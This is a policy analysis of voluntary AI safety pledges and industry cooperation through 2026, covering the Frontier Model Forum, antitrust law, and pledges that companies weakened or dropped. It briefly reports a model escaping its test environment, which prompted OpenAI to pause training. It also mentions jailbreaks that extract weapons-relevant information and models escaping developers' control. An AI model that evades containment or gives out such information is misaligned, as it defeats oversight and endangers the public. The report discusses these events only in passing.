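The Forum admits only developers, which makes it easier to discuss secrets, since every member has something to lose from a leak. It also means members have little reason to complain in public. Access Now could embarrass the Partnership by leaving, but the Forum has no comparable member, and outsiders know about its work mostly from what it publishes.

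### What Forum members tell one another

The founders wanted the Forum to provide a secure way of sharing information about risks, but it took 20 months to reach an agreement. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, the organisation spent a year defining the scope with the companies' experts and lawyers, and every member signed. The announcement is from March 2025. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists what the agreement covers:

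- *Vulnerabilities* are flaws in a model or its safeguards. They include jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its rules, and ways of corrupting its training data.
- *Threats* are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it, including who may be responsible and how they operate.
- *Capabilities of concern* are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to develop biological weapons, attacking computer systems or acting autonomously.

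Suppose Google's staff discover a prompt that makes Gemini explain how to culture a dangerous virus, and suspect that it also works on other models. If they pass it to OpenAI and Anthropic, those companies can test it and block it before an attacker tries it on their models. Google loses almost nothing, because the prompt reveals little about how it built Gemini. A company reveals more when it shares a capability of concern. If it warns its rivals that its unreleased model can find serious software flaws, it also tells them how far ahead it is.

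In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had "successfully shared the covered information". Its examples were security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. It said the exchange had helped companies make their models safer and had supported work on prompts that could serve either legitimate or dangerous purposes in biology and cybersecurity. None of the examples was a warning about a new capability, the kind of information a company would lose most by sharing. The Forum gave no figures for how much members had shared and did not mention any release that a company had changed as a result. A reply in *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, a discussion on the website GreaterWrong, points out that the full agreement isn't public, so outsiders can't tell whether or how the Forum enforces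 it.

For now the agreement covers only the six members. The Forum planned to try sharing information with other frontier developers, which would help with jailbreaks that work on many companies' models. Its original mandate also included sharing with governments, but companies' briefings to officials remain voluntary and often informal. In a May policy brief, the Frontier Model Forum (2026) called for clearer frameworks and protections to encourage sharing. This suggests that members still withhold some information for fear of legal or commercial consequences, though an industry body would probably ask for legal protection anyway.

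### Cooperation against copying

The best-known use of the Forum concerns distillation by competitors, which threatens its members' profits. In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a more capable "teacher". Companies routinely distill their own models, but most forbid competitors to distill them. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported in April, citing unnamed sources, that the three companies had begun using the Forum to share information about attempts to distill their models. According to Claw Times, a technology news site, OpenAI confirmed its participation, while Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment.

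The companies have a practical reason to share information. In a September advisory, three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), accused six Chinese developers of extracting billions of tokens, or fragments of text, from American models. The agencies say the copiers spread their requests across several providers so that no single provider can detect them. If a copier splits its requests evenly among three companies, each may see what looks like an ordinary large customer, and they can find the pattern only by comparing records.

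AI companies have a much stronger incentive to cooperate against unauthorised copying than on most safety measures. American officials estimate that such copying costs the country's AI companies billions of dollars a year in lost profits, according to Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google team up to stop Chinese AI distillation threat* (2026). A company that reports a suspicious account to its rivals loses little and gains if they block the same copier, since the copier competes with all of them. By contrast, if a company delays a model for another month of testing, it may lose customers to the rivals it is cooperating with.

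The two aims overlap somewhat, because a copied model may have the original's dangerous abilities without its safeguards. Still, cooperation against copying mainly shows that rivals can run a shared channel when they all profit from it, and is weak evidence that they would use it for something that costs them money. Signing the same pledge also does not seem to have created much trust between the two sides. Two of the six accused developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, had signed the Seoul commitments alongside the American companies.

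### The plan for a Standards Authority for Frontier AI

A more ambitious joint organisation is under discussion. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis proposed that the United States create a body, funded mostly by industry, to test the most powerful AI systems before their release. On 15 September OpenAI said it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google, according to an AFP report in The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). OpenAI said the model was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokers. Its policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the three companies had been in contact for several weeks. Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not immediately respond to Bloomberg's questions, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026).

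The more specific details come from unnamed sources. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, published on 24 September, reported that the three companies hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027, without government oversight. They tentatively called it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The fullest account of the report is in Chinese, by 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. It lists four planned functions:

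- supporting outside tests of models before their release
- setting rules for how developers report safety and security incidents
- specifying how laboratories should carry out the voluntary commitments they have already made
- certifying independent auditors

The third function bears directly on whether pledges work. If the companies agreed on what their vaguer promises require, outsiders could check each company against the same definition, though the companies could also define their old promises leniently. The fourth could settle who is qualified to audit companies under the White House accord of September 2026.

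The working group had not decided whether the authority should test models itself. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already does some of this, but some members thought it lacked the resources to keep up. Keeping the authority independent could also be difficult. Two possible scientific advisers were Beth Barnes, whose organisation METR evaluates models for two of the three companies, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. According to the same account, the group had not formally approached everyone on its list.

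The three companies reportedly turned to self-regulation because their first plan had failed. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) explains that they wanted a body with federal oversight, and that the White House drafted an executive order but it did not win enough support within the administration. The Chinese account attributes the delay to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang. It also reports that the White House told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government became more involved. The Hugging Face break-in had made the need seem more urgent.

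FINRA would be a hard model to follow. US brokers that deal with the public must join it, it can fine or expel them, and a federal agency supervises it. No law would oblige an AI developer to join the proposed authority, and Stan notes that nobody has set out what enforcement powers it would have. Without such powers, a member that disliked a standard could leave.

The authority would start with only three companies, although the Frontier Model Forum has six. Sources expected Meta and many developers of open models to be left out of the first round of evaluations, though the standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough. Some people in the industry worry that the authority would decide which models count as "frontier" and that competitors might have to meet standards they did not help write. Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of Cohere, had already accused the leading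 American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He agreed that AI needs guardrails, but wrote that "the dispute is over who writes them". His company had written deployment advice with OpenAI in 2022, so he was not objecting to joint standards as such.

Gomez has a commercial interest in the argument, but the risk is real. A test that costs $5 million is a small expense for Google and could be prohibitive for a start-up. The authority could ease this fear by publishing its thresholds, giving smaller developers a vote and charging according to a company's size. None of the reported plans settles these points or the terms of membership.

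A person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum raised a different doubt, that companies and politicians sometimes respond to public concern by founding an organisation, whether or not it solves the problem. As of early December 2026, the three companies were not known to have launched the authority, so this doubt could not yet be tested. If the authority opens, the first useful evidence will come when it sets a standard that one of its founders has trouble meeting.

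### The cryptography statement of December 2026

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published a joint statement on their websites (Anthropic, 2026). While testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the new post-quantum standards, which are designed to resist attacks by quantum computers. Fortune's *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (Ma, 2026) called it a "rare joint statement".

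Most joint statements describe what the signatories believe or will do. Much of this one reports what they had already done.

| What the companies said | When | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|
| They told the US government about the weaknesses | Already done | The government referred to the discoveries in an announcement on 2 December |
| They restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models | Already done | Very little |
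| They are not publishing their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries | Current | Whether either company publishes them later |
| They are adding safeguards to stop their models helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography | Under way | Partly, by testing the public models |
| They will move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography | First half of 2027, with critical systems earlier | Partly, since anyone who connects to a public server can see which methods it offers |

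The statement cannot have caused the acts that came before it, but the companies might have influenced each other in private. They had a good reason to coordinate, because if one published its methods, the other would gain little by keeping its own secret. Each gave up the chance to claim a famous discovery, and by withholding the exact dates they also avoided a public argument about who was first. This is one of the few cases in which two rivals jointly reported giving up something valuable.

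But each company had strong reasons of its own to withhold its findings, and might well have done so without the other. Both depend on the cryptography in question, and either would face a public outcry if its publication helped criminals. They were also consulting the government closely on what to disclose and when.

In their statement, the companies did not announce a pause in the research, although The New York Times had reported in the preceding days that the US National Security Agency had asked both of them for one. They argued that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act, and cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. They restricted who could see the results but did not say that they would look for fewer of them. The most useful test of the statement will be the migration,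 because it has a date and costs money. The companies said they had brought the migration plan forward by years, so meeting the date would at least be a change from what they had intended before the discoveries.

### What antitrust law allows

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements between competitors as illegal whatever the reason for them, such as agreements to fix prices or divide up customers. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", which weighs an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits to competition. Section 1 does not apply to decisions that a company makes alone, because they are not agreements.

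| What rival developers might do | Risk under US antitrust law | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Each decides independently to test for longer | Low | There is no agreement |
| Share jailbreaks or details of an attack | Low, if they share nothing else | It improves their products without limiting competition |
| Write a common safety standard | Moderate | It is usually lawful, but can be used to exclude competitors |
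| Exchange prices or confidential launch plans | High | It helps them to avoid competing |
| Agree to delay models or limit their abilities | High | It restricts what customers can buy |

Good intentions may not make an agreement in the last row legal. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had forbidden its members to bid against one another on price. The society argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public, but the Court refused to accept that competition itself was too dangerous. AI developers that agreed to slow down would be making a similar argument about competition on speed.

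In his September essay, Dario Amodei asked the US government to "mediate or at least enable" cooperation on safety, as Yildirim (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount*. He wanted a narrow antitrust waiver for certain conversations. A US waiver would not apply in other countries, and Constantin (2026) notes in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* that the companies have nobody to ask for one in Europe.

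Sam Altman took a different view two days later. He welcomed federal legislation but wrote that "we do not believe we need to wait for an anti-trust exemption" to begin. Constantin (2026) reports in *Sam Altman* that he pointed to work OpenAI could do by itself, such as writing a safety case (a documented argument that a system is safe enough) before any training run likely to increase capability significantly. His point holds for such work, because no competitor has to agree to it. Lehane went further, saying that the three companies needed no waiver to coordinate on safety and comparing them to airlines, which help one another prevent accidents. The comparison works for sharing information about dangerous faults, but it would not cover an agreement by the airlines to fly less often.

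Most of the antitrust experts whom the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, consulted in November also thought that existing law could distinguish narrow safety cooperation from an agreement to suppress competition. The Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) quotes them anonymously. Many wanted guidance from the competition agencies, such as letters in which the Justice Department tells companies in advance whether it would challenge a proposed arrangement. Few wanted Congress to pass an exemption, and one warned that industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the companies' request for an exemption a ruse.

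Congress has considered a bill by Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff that would let AI companies share information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to extract their data. In September an unnamed source told Bloomberg that the proposal had become part of the annual defence bill. The proposal would protect roughly what the Frontier Model Forum already does, including its work against copying, but companies that agreed to delay a model would face the same legal risk as before.

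On 18 September four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's AI business) and Google, alleging that the companies had illegally agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. ABC15's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) notes the alleged harm to paying subscribers. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint uses no leaked documents. The complaint treats Amodei's essay as an offer and Altman's reply as an acceptance, and claims that the agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". It cites Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk. The consumers do not allege that the safety concerns are fake.

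The plaintiffs will need to prove an agreement, and companies that say similar things have not necessarily made one. The natural defence is that each company decided for itself, and so was not changed by its rivals' promises. Developers therefore have a legal reason to understate one another's influence, at least when they delay or withhold a product, and a reason to overstate it when they want public credit for cooperating. What they say about that influence is not good evidence of why they acted.

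## Promises that were weakened or dropped

If a company keeps a promise even when that becomes difficult, such as when a rival pulls ahead, a customer objects or a new government loses interest, the promise may be restraining it. The two best-known reversals, by Google in 2025 and Anthropic in 2026, concerned promises that each company had made alone. But each company, or part of it, had also signed a joint pledge on the same subject, so it is easy to mistake these reversals for breaches of the joint pledges.

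### The 2018 pledge on autonomous weapons

Those who signed the Future of Life Institute's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge* (2018) promised not to take part in or "support" developing, making, trading or using lethal autonomous weapons. The pledge describes these weapons as "selecting and engaging targets without human intervention", so it does not cover a drone that proposes a target and waits for a person to approve the strike.

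The Future of Life Institute (2018) announced a pledge against autonomous weapons on 18 July 2018 and counted more than 160 companies and organisations and 2,400 individuals as signatories. Google DeepMind signed as an organisation. Its three founders, Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, also signed as individuals, according to WHYY's *AI innovators take pledge against autonomous killer weapons*. Jeff Dean, who led AI research at Google, signed too, as Australian Defence Magazine's *Global tech leaders in pledge against autonomous weapons* reported, but Google itself did not. Some of the signatories had previously asked the United Nations to consider regulating such weapons, but DSIAC's *Elon Musk, Google DeepMind Founders, and Others Sign Pledge* (2018) noted that this was their first promise about their own work. The signatories called for laws against the weapons and made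 their promise because no such laws existed.

The pledge has no end date, and Google DeepMind has not publicly withdrawn from it. In February 2025, Google dropped a separate promise not to pursue a list of applications, including weapons and other technologies mainly intended to injure people. The list was part of the AI principles that Google published in June 2018, a month before the pledge was announced, after thousands of employees protested against its work on a Pentagon project to analyse drone footage.

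| | Joint pledge | Google's own principle |
|---|---|---|
| Who made it | Google DeepMind, other organisations and individuals | Google alone |
| Whom it bound | The signatories | All of Google, including DeepMind |
| What it ruled out | Weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention | All weapons, and other technologies mainly intended to injure people |
| What happened to it | No known withdrawal | Google removed it in February 2025 |

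Google removed its whole list of restricted uses, which included surveillance that violated international norms. In a joint blog post explaining the new principles, Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior vice-president at Google, pointed to global competition for leadership in AI. They argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments should work together on AI that, among other things, supports national security. In the new principles, Google promises human oversight and respect for international law but no longer rules out particular uses.

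Human Rights Watch responded that the reversal showed why voluntary principles cannot replace binding law. The reversal seems to have done Google little harm. Some of DeepMind's London staff began trying to unionise that spring, partly because of the change, but Google could now compete for military work that its old principle had ruled out.

Google did not break the joint pledge just by removing the principle, and no public evidence shows that Google DeepMind has helped to build a weapon that chooses and attacks its own targets. But the pledge matters more now, because Google's broader rule kept DeepMind well away from anything the pledge prohibited. The pledge is also hard to apply. DeepMind builds the models that Google sells, so if a military customer put one into an autonomous weapon, the company would have to argue that supplying the model did not "support" the weapon's development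 or use. Under the pledge, nobody is responsible for deciding whether that argument is right.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

In Seoul, companies jointly promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its severe risks below their own thresholds. Anthropic had already made a similar promise on its own in September 2023, in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, under which the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety measures fell behind.

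The policy bound only Anthropic, and it had an escape clause from the beginning. According to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Anthropic could originally loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, in 2024, allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of the same danger thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have to urge the US government to act.

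On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced this arrangement with version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Most of the demanding measures are now recommendations for the industry, including protection of model weights against theft by most state-backed attackers. Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". An appendix describes three situations in which Anthropic would respond to what competitors do.

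| Situation | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and clearly no competitor soon will | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it has a significant lead |
| All competitors with such models, or about to have them, can make that argument | Match or exceed their safety, delaying if necessary |
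| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

For now, only a model that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one counts as "highly capable". Even with such a model, Anthropic does not promise to delay in the most worrying situation, a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. The first promise applies only if Anthropic is well ahead, and the second only if every relevant competitor is careful.

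Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic has reversed its default. It used to start from strong safeguards, which it could lower if its rivals lacked them. Now it starts from weaker ones and will strengthen them if its rivals strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead. In a stag hunt, both rules allow a company to skip a safety step when its rival skips it. The rules differ when the company is unsure what its rival will do, which is most of the time.

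Anthropic's main defence is that a pause by one careful company could leave the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace. It acknowledges that "this situation has not yet arisen", so it gave up the promise before having to choose between keeping it and falling behind. In the announcement, Anthropic (2026) gives three further reasons:

- Its tests could not show clearly whether a model had passed a danger threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, but a long laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.
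- The US government had come to favour competitiveness over safety, so other companies were unlikely to have to follow.
- Some of the strongest safeguards might be impossible for one company. It cites a RAND report that considers security against the most capable states "currently not possible" and likely to need government help.

The old rule could also have discouraged Anthropic from honestly concluding that a model was dangerous, because that conclusion would have required a pause. Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, in which it can acknowledge high risk without having to pause.

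Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive saying that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Competition matters, but most of the difficulties of acting alone were foreseeable in 2023. Anthropic says it recognised at the time that it probably could not take some of the later precautions alone. It hoped that governments would be ready to coordinate by the time those precautions were needed.

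The old policy probably changed Anthropic's conduct in one respect. Anthropic says that, to meet its own standard, it developed better systems for blocking dangerous requests about chemical and biological weapons, and that it activated the full set of safeguards in May 2025. It kept them in version 3.0. Anthropic is not a neutral judge, but the policy had specified the safeguards before the models needed them, so this is better evidence that a promise had an effect than exists for most joint statements. The policy was also backed by a designated officer, a board that approved changes and a process for employees to report violations.

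### What the critics answered

Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reported that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some now considered every laboratory's safety promises worthless. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group often critical of the industry, said Anthropic was dropping the "veneer of safety" it had used to market itself (AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*).

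Williams and Freund were less hostile. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever really pause, and thought it better for a company to admit its limits than to maintain a promise it would not honor. But they found that Anthropic had let people believe the commitment was firmer than it was. They also thought that a pause by a leading company would have been a credible warning that could have moved governments to act, and that no report was likely to have the same effect. They worried that other companies might copy the weaker commitment without copying the new reports. Anthropic still mostly sets its own goals, judges its own progress and chooses what to redact.

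*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) uses a definition of accountability that requires someone to be able to see what an organisation does, demand reasons for it and impose consequences. The Risk Reports help with the first two, but nobody outside Anthropic can use one to stop a release.

The most prominent criticism came on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. *The MisAnthropic Statement* accuses the company of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and says that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". The Center for AI Safety organised the statement, and had also organised the 2023 statement on extinction risk that Anthropic's chief executive signed. The Center's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) calls the signers of the new statement a "rare coalition". They include the psychologist Steven Pinker, the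 Turing Award winner Judea Pearl, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible.

*'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) lists the center's charges that Anthropic warned about self-improving AI while presenting it to investors as an advantage, dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, and lobbied to weaken safety bills. The charge about pausing is essentially correct, although the old commitment was never unconditional. The statement's claim that Anthropic "quietly" weakened its pledges is less fair as a description of the February change, which the company announced in a long post listing what had not worked.

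Two of the signers, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute and Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, lead organisations that had ranked Anthropic first for safety. Signing was consistent with those rankings, since the best company in a group can still be unsafe. But critics judged Anthropic more harshly than competitors that had promised less, because it had used its reputation for safety to recruit staff and attract investors. Any company that builds its reputation on promises may face the same problem.

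Investors do not seem to have minded. The share sale was the largest ever, raising more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #86*). One day was too short for the statement to affect the sale much, but investors had known about the change of policy for nearly nine months. The known harm to Anthropic was a loss of trust among people who follow AI safety closely.

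Anthropic's policy no longer guarantees what the company promised in Seoul, but Anthropic has not visibly broken that promise. The Seoul text makes no exception for careless competitors, so a company that found a model's risk intolerable and released it anyway because of a rival would be in breach. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy leaves room for such a decision, but Anthropic has not announced one. It could also avoid a breach by raising its risk thresholds, since the Seoul terms let it set its own.

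### OpenAI's escape clause

OpenAI, another Seoul signatory, had made its safeguards conditional in April 2025. Its safety framework had previously required a model's risk to be below set levels before the company released the model or, for the most serious risks, developed it further. In the revised version, OpenAI wrote that if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall danger, and still keep its protections stronger than the rival's.

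The reasoning, which resembles Anthropic's, is that one company protects few people by refusing to offer a dangerous ability that is already freely available elsewhere. This is convincing when any customer can get the ability from a competitor, but much less so for risks that add up, such as models escaping their developers' control, because a second careless developer creates a second chance of an accident.

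The larger problem is that each company's restraint comes to depend on the least careful developer. Suppose five companies have such clauses, and each has a 5% chance in any year of releasing a dangerous model without safeguards. If those chances are independent, there is about a 23% chance that at least one does so, which frees the other four to weaken their own protections. With ten companies, the chance is about 40%. A developer that never signed anything could also free the others by releasing such a model. OpenAI's requirement to announce any change reduces this problem a little, since rivals would know that a safeguard had been relaxed and could argue about whether the reason was good.

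OpenAI has not publicly invoked the clause, and adopting it has done the company no visible harm. Like Anthropic's new policy, the clause allows an exception that was not in the company's Seoul promise.

### The call to slow development in September 2026

The leaders of the largest laboratories have agreed most openly on the third subject, slowing down, but have promised the least on it. In an essay published on 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei wrote, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." Sam Altman replied that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier", and Elon Musk wrote, "Dario is right" (Brewster, 2026, *'Dario is right'*). Isaac (2026) reported in *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development* that Demis Hassabis also agreed.

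The four men posted separately rather than signing a joint document. None of them named a rate of progress, a date or a consequence for continuing as before, and none explicitly committed his company to slowing down. Amodei hoped the leading laboratories could agree on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress", according to ABC News, but wanted governments to help. He wrote that even after slowing, "progress will still seem fast". A company could therefore release powerful models every month without contradicting what its leader had said.

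Their stated reason was that safety research could not keep up. They were also under pressure. *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*, in The Times of Israel, reported that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, had just left the industry and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives". In July, more than a thousand employees of leading developers had petitioned for tools that would let the developers slow down together. The signature count on the petition's website, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), later reached 1,386. President Trump blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerating the danger, which made government help look unlikely.

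Some slowing had begun before the chief executives agreed it was needed. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI had paused its frontier training and moved resources to safety after a model escaped its test environment. The next day, *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) compared the industry to a motor race under a yellow flag, when drivers may not overtake, but noted that the companies had no formal agreement to slow down. The September posts cannot have caused OpenAI's pause, though the pause may have made it easier for Altman to agree with Amodei.

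Anthropic took the clearest later step. On 30 November, Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that the company had put off pre-training its next model until at least January because of safety and security concerns. Pre-training is the long first stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data, so delaying it usually delays everything that follows. Anthropic had given up its promise to pause nine months earlier, so it evidently did not need the promise in order to delay. Having such a promise would not have guaranteed a delay either.

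OpenAI said it would not sell shares to the public in 2026 while it continued its safety work, according to ABC News. That decision may have cost OpenAI money and so could be a sign of its commitment, but a company recovering from a serious security incident might have had trouble selling shares on good terms anyway. Musk's company was meanwhile increasing its spending on AI, as Isaac noted, and neither it nor Google has announced a comparable pause.

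### Releases in October and November

Developers do not appear to have slowed their releases. OpenAI published the card for GPT-6 Sol and Luna on 7 October, and Google released Gemini 4 Argon later that month. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra soon afterwards. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many benchmarks into one capability index, gave Fable 5.2 a record score of 174. That was five points above the previous record, set by GPT-6 Astra, which was released in September. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since 2024, or two to three points every two months.

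But this is weak evidence of what the companies did after 12 September. Developers probably began training these models well before then, and Amodei proposed slowing the improvement of models rather than withholding finished ones. A delay in pre-training that lasts until January would show up in releases later in 2027. Shelving a finished model would not prove much either, because its developer could still use it for research, as OpenAI and Anthropic did when they found the cryptographic weaknesses with models they had not released.

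To judge whether developers have slowed down, one first has to define the term. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, take pacing to mean controlling when AI systems above a specified level of capability are developed. This is a better standard than counting releases, because it covers internal models and asks when a particular ability arrives. Several kinds of evidence would help to apply it:

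- A gap between large training runs that is clearly longer than the company's earlier ones, confirmed by evaluators with access to its records.
- A published limit on the computing power or capability of the next model, which the company then observes even though a rival has gone beyond it.
- A best score on Epoch's index below about 183 in September 2027. That is where the earlier trend would lead from GPT-6 Astra's 169.

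The last would be the easiest to check but the weakest evidence of a deliberate choice, since progress might slow because the technology had become harder to improve or because companies were hiding their best models. Even the first would not prove that one company had slowed because its rivals agreed to do the same. Knowing whether Anthropic resumes training early if Google or OpenAI does not hold back would help answer that question.

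Critics disagree about whether the proposed slowdown would be enough. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, quotes Amodei's view that pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate with China. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, much longer than the American lead. By that standard, a few months' delay at one company would be a slowdown but would hardly reduce the danger.

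### Promises that companies kept under pressure

After Donald Trump won the presidency in November 2024, FedScoop, in *Where Biden’s voluntary AI commitments go from here*, asked all sixteen signatories of the Biden White House's 2023 commitments whether they would keep them. Only Inflection, Scale AI and Nvidia indicated that they would. Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment, while OpenAI, Amazon, IBM and Salesforce replied in general terms without confirming that they would. Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution expected federal pressure on the companies to fall and safety to become a lower priority.

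The companies still did much of what they had promised. Leading developers published more model cards in 2025 and 2026, and more of them agreed to government testing. Prem Trivedi of New America, a Washington think tank, had told FedScoop that the commitments were broad and not "game-changing", and FedScoop noted that they often covered work the companies were likely to do anyway. This explains why companies kept the promises after the government that had asked for them left office. It also means that keeping them is weak evidence that signing mattered.

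Anthropic refused to relax its limits on military use under government pressure. It barred customers from using its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that operate without human control. In February 2026, the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, demanded that Anthropic allow any lawful use. Anthropic refused, and Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. The department also moved to label the company a supply chain risk, which threatened its business with defence contractors. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* covered both this dispute and the end of the pause commitment because they happened within days of each other.

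Within one week, Anthropic's leaders gave up their promise to pause and defended their military limits at considerable expense. The limits named two specific uses, and the customer was already asking for permission, so everyone would have noticed if Anthropic had given way. The promise to pause concerned a future danger that the company had found hard to measure. Keeping it would also have meant falling behind every rival, while the military limits mainly cost Anthropic one very large customer. The limits were not a joint pledge, and Anthropic may have expected the refusal to help it with employees and other customers. But the case shows that a company can keep a clearly defined promise even when it loses a major customer by doing so.

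### Why promises lapsed

Each company that reversed a promise blamed competition. Google cited competition between countries, and others cited competition between developers. This explanation is convenient for the companies because it makes their decisions look forced, but it fits the pattern of which promises they weakened, since those were the ones that could have left them behind their competitors.

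| Promise | Made jointly? | Main pressure | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No part in autonomous weapons (2018) | Yes | Military customers | No known withdrawal or breach by Google DeepMind |
| Google's refusal to build weapons (2018) | No | International competition and military customers | Removed in 2025 |
| Anthropic's commitment to pause (2023) | No | Rivals | Dropped in 2026 |
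| White House commitments (2023) | Yes | Change of government | Companies continued many of the practices |
| Halting if risks are intolerable (2024) | Yes | Rivals | Still in force, but some signatories' own policies allow exceptions |
| Anthropic's limits on military use | No | A government customer | Kept in February 2026, at a cost |

Customers influenced Google's decision, though Anthropic's refusal shows that companies do not always do what customers want. The change of government had an indirect effect, since Anthropic cited an unsympathetic political climate as a reason not to expect rules that would bind its competitors. Vague wording mostly let companies act as they liked while still claiming to keep a promise, so it was rarely the reason they abandoned one.

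A promise can also end when staff leave, especially if it depends on a few people inside the company. In July 2023, OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team working on how to control highly capable AI. The team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Fortune reported that the team had never received the promised share. Coxon's departure in 2026, by contrast, added to the pressure on his former employers to say they would slow down.

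No company formally withdrew from any of the three joint pledges in the table. The companies rewrote their own policies instead. A company's employees are expected to follow its own policy, so the company has to change that policy before they can act differently. But a joint pledge with no office, inspector or complaints procedure can stay on a website unchanged whatever its signatories do, so the lack of withdrawals doesn't show that joint pledges are stronger.

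## When voluntary promises gain legal force

A joint pledge with no inspector or penalty can gain legal force if a legislature requires what companies have already promised, or if a prosecutor treats a company's promise as a claim about its business and sues because the claim is misleading. Either makes it harder to tell whether the pledge itself changed what a company did, because a developer that publishes a safety report under threat of a fine may be doing so to avoid the fine rather than to keep its promise.

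### From the Seoul promises to three sets of rules

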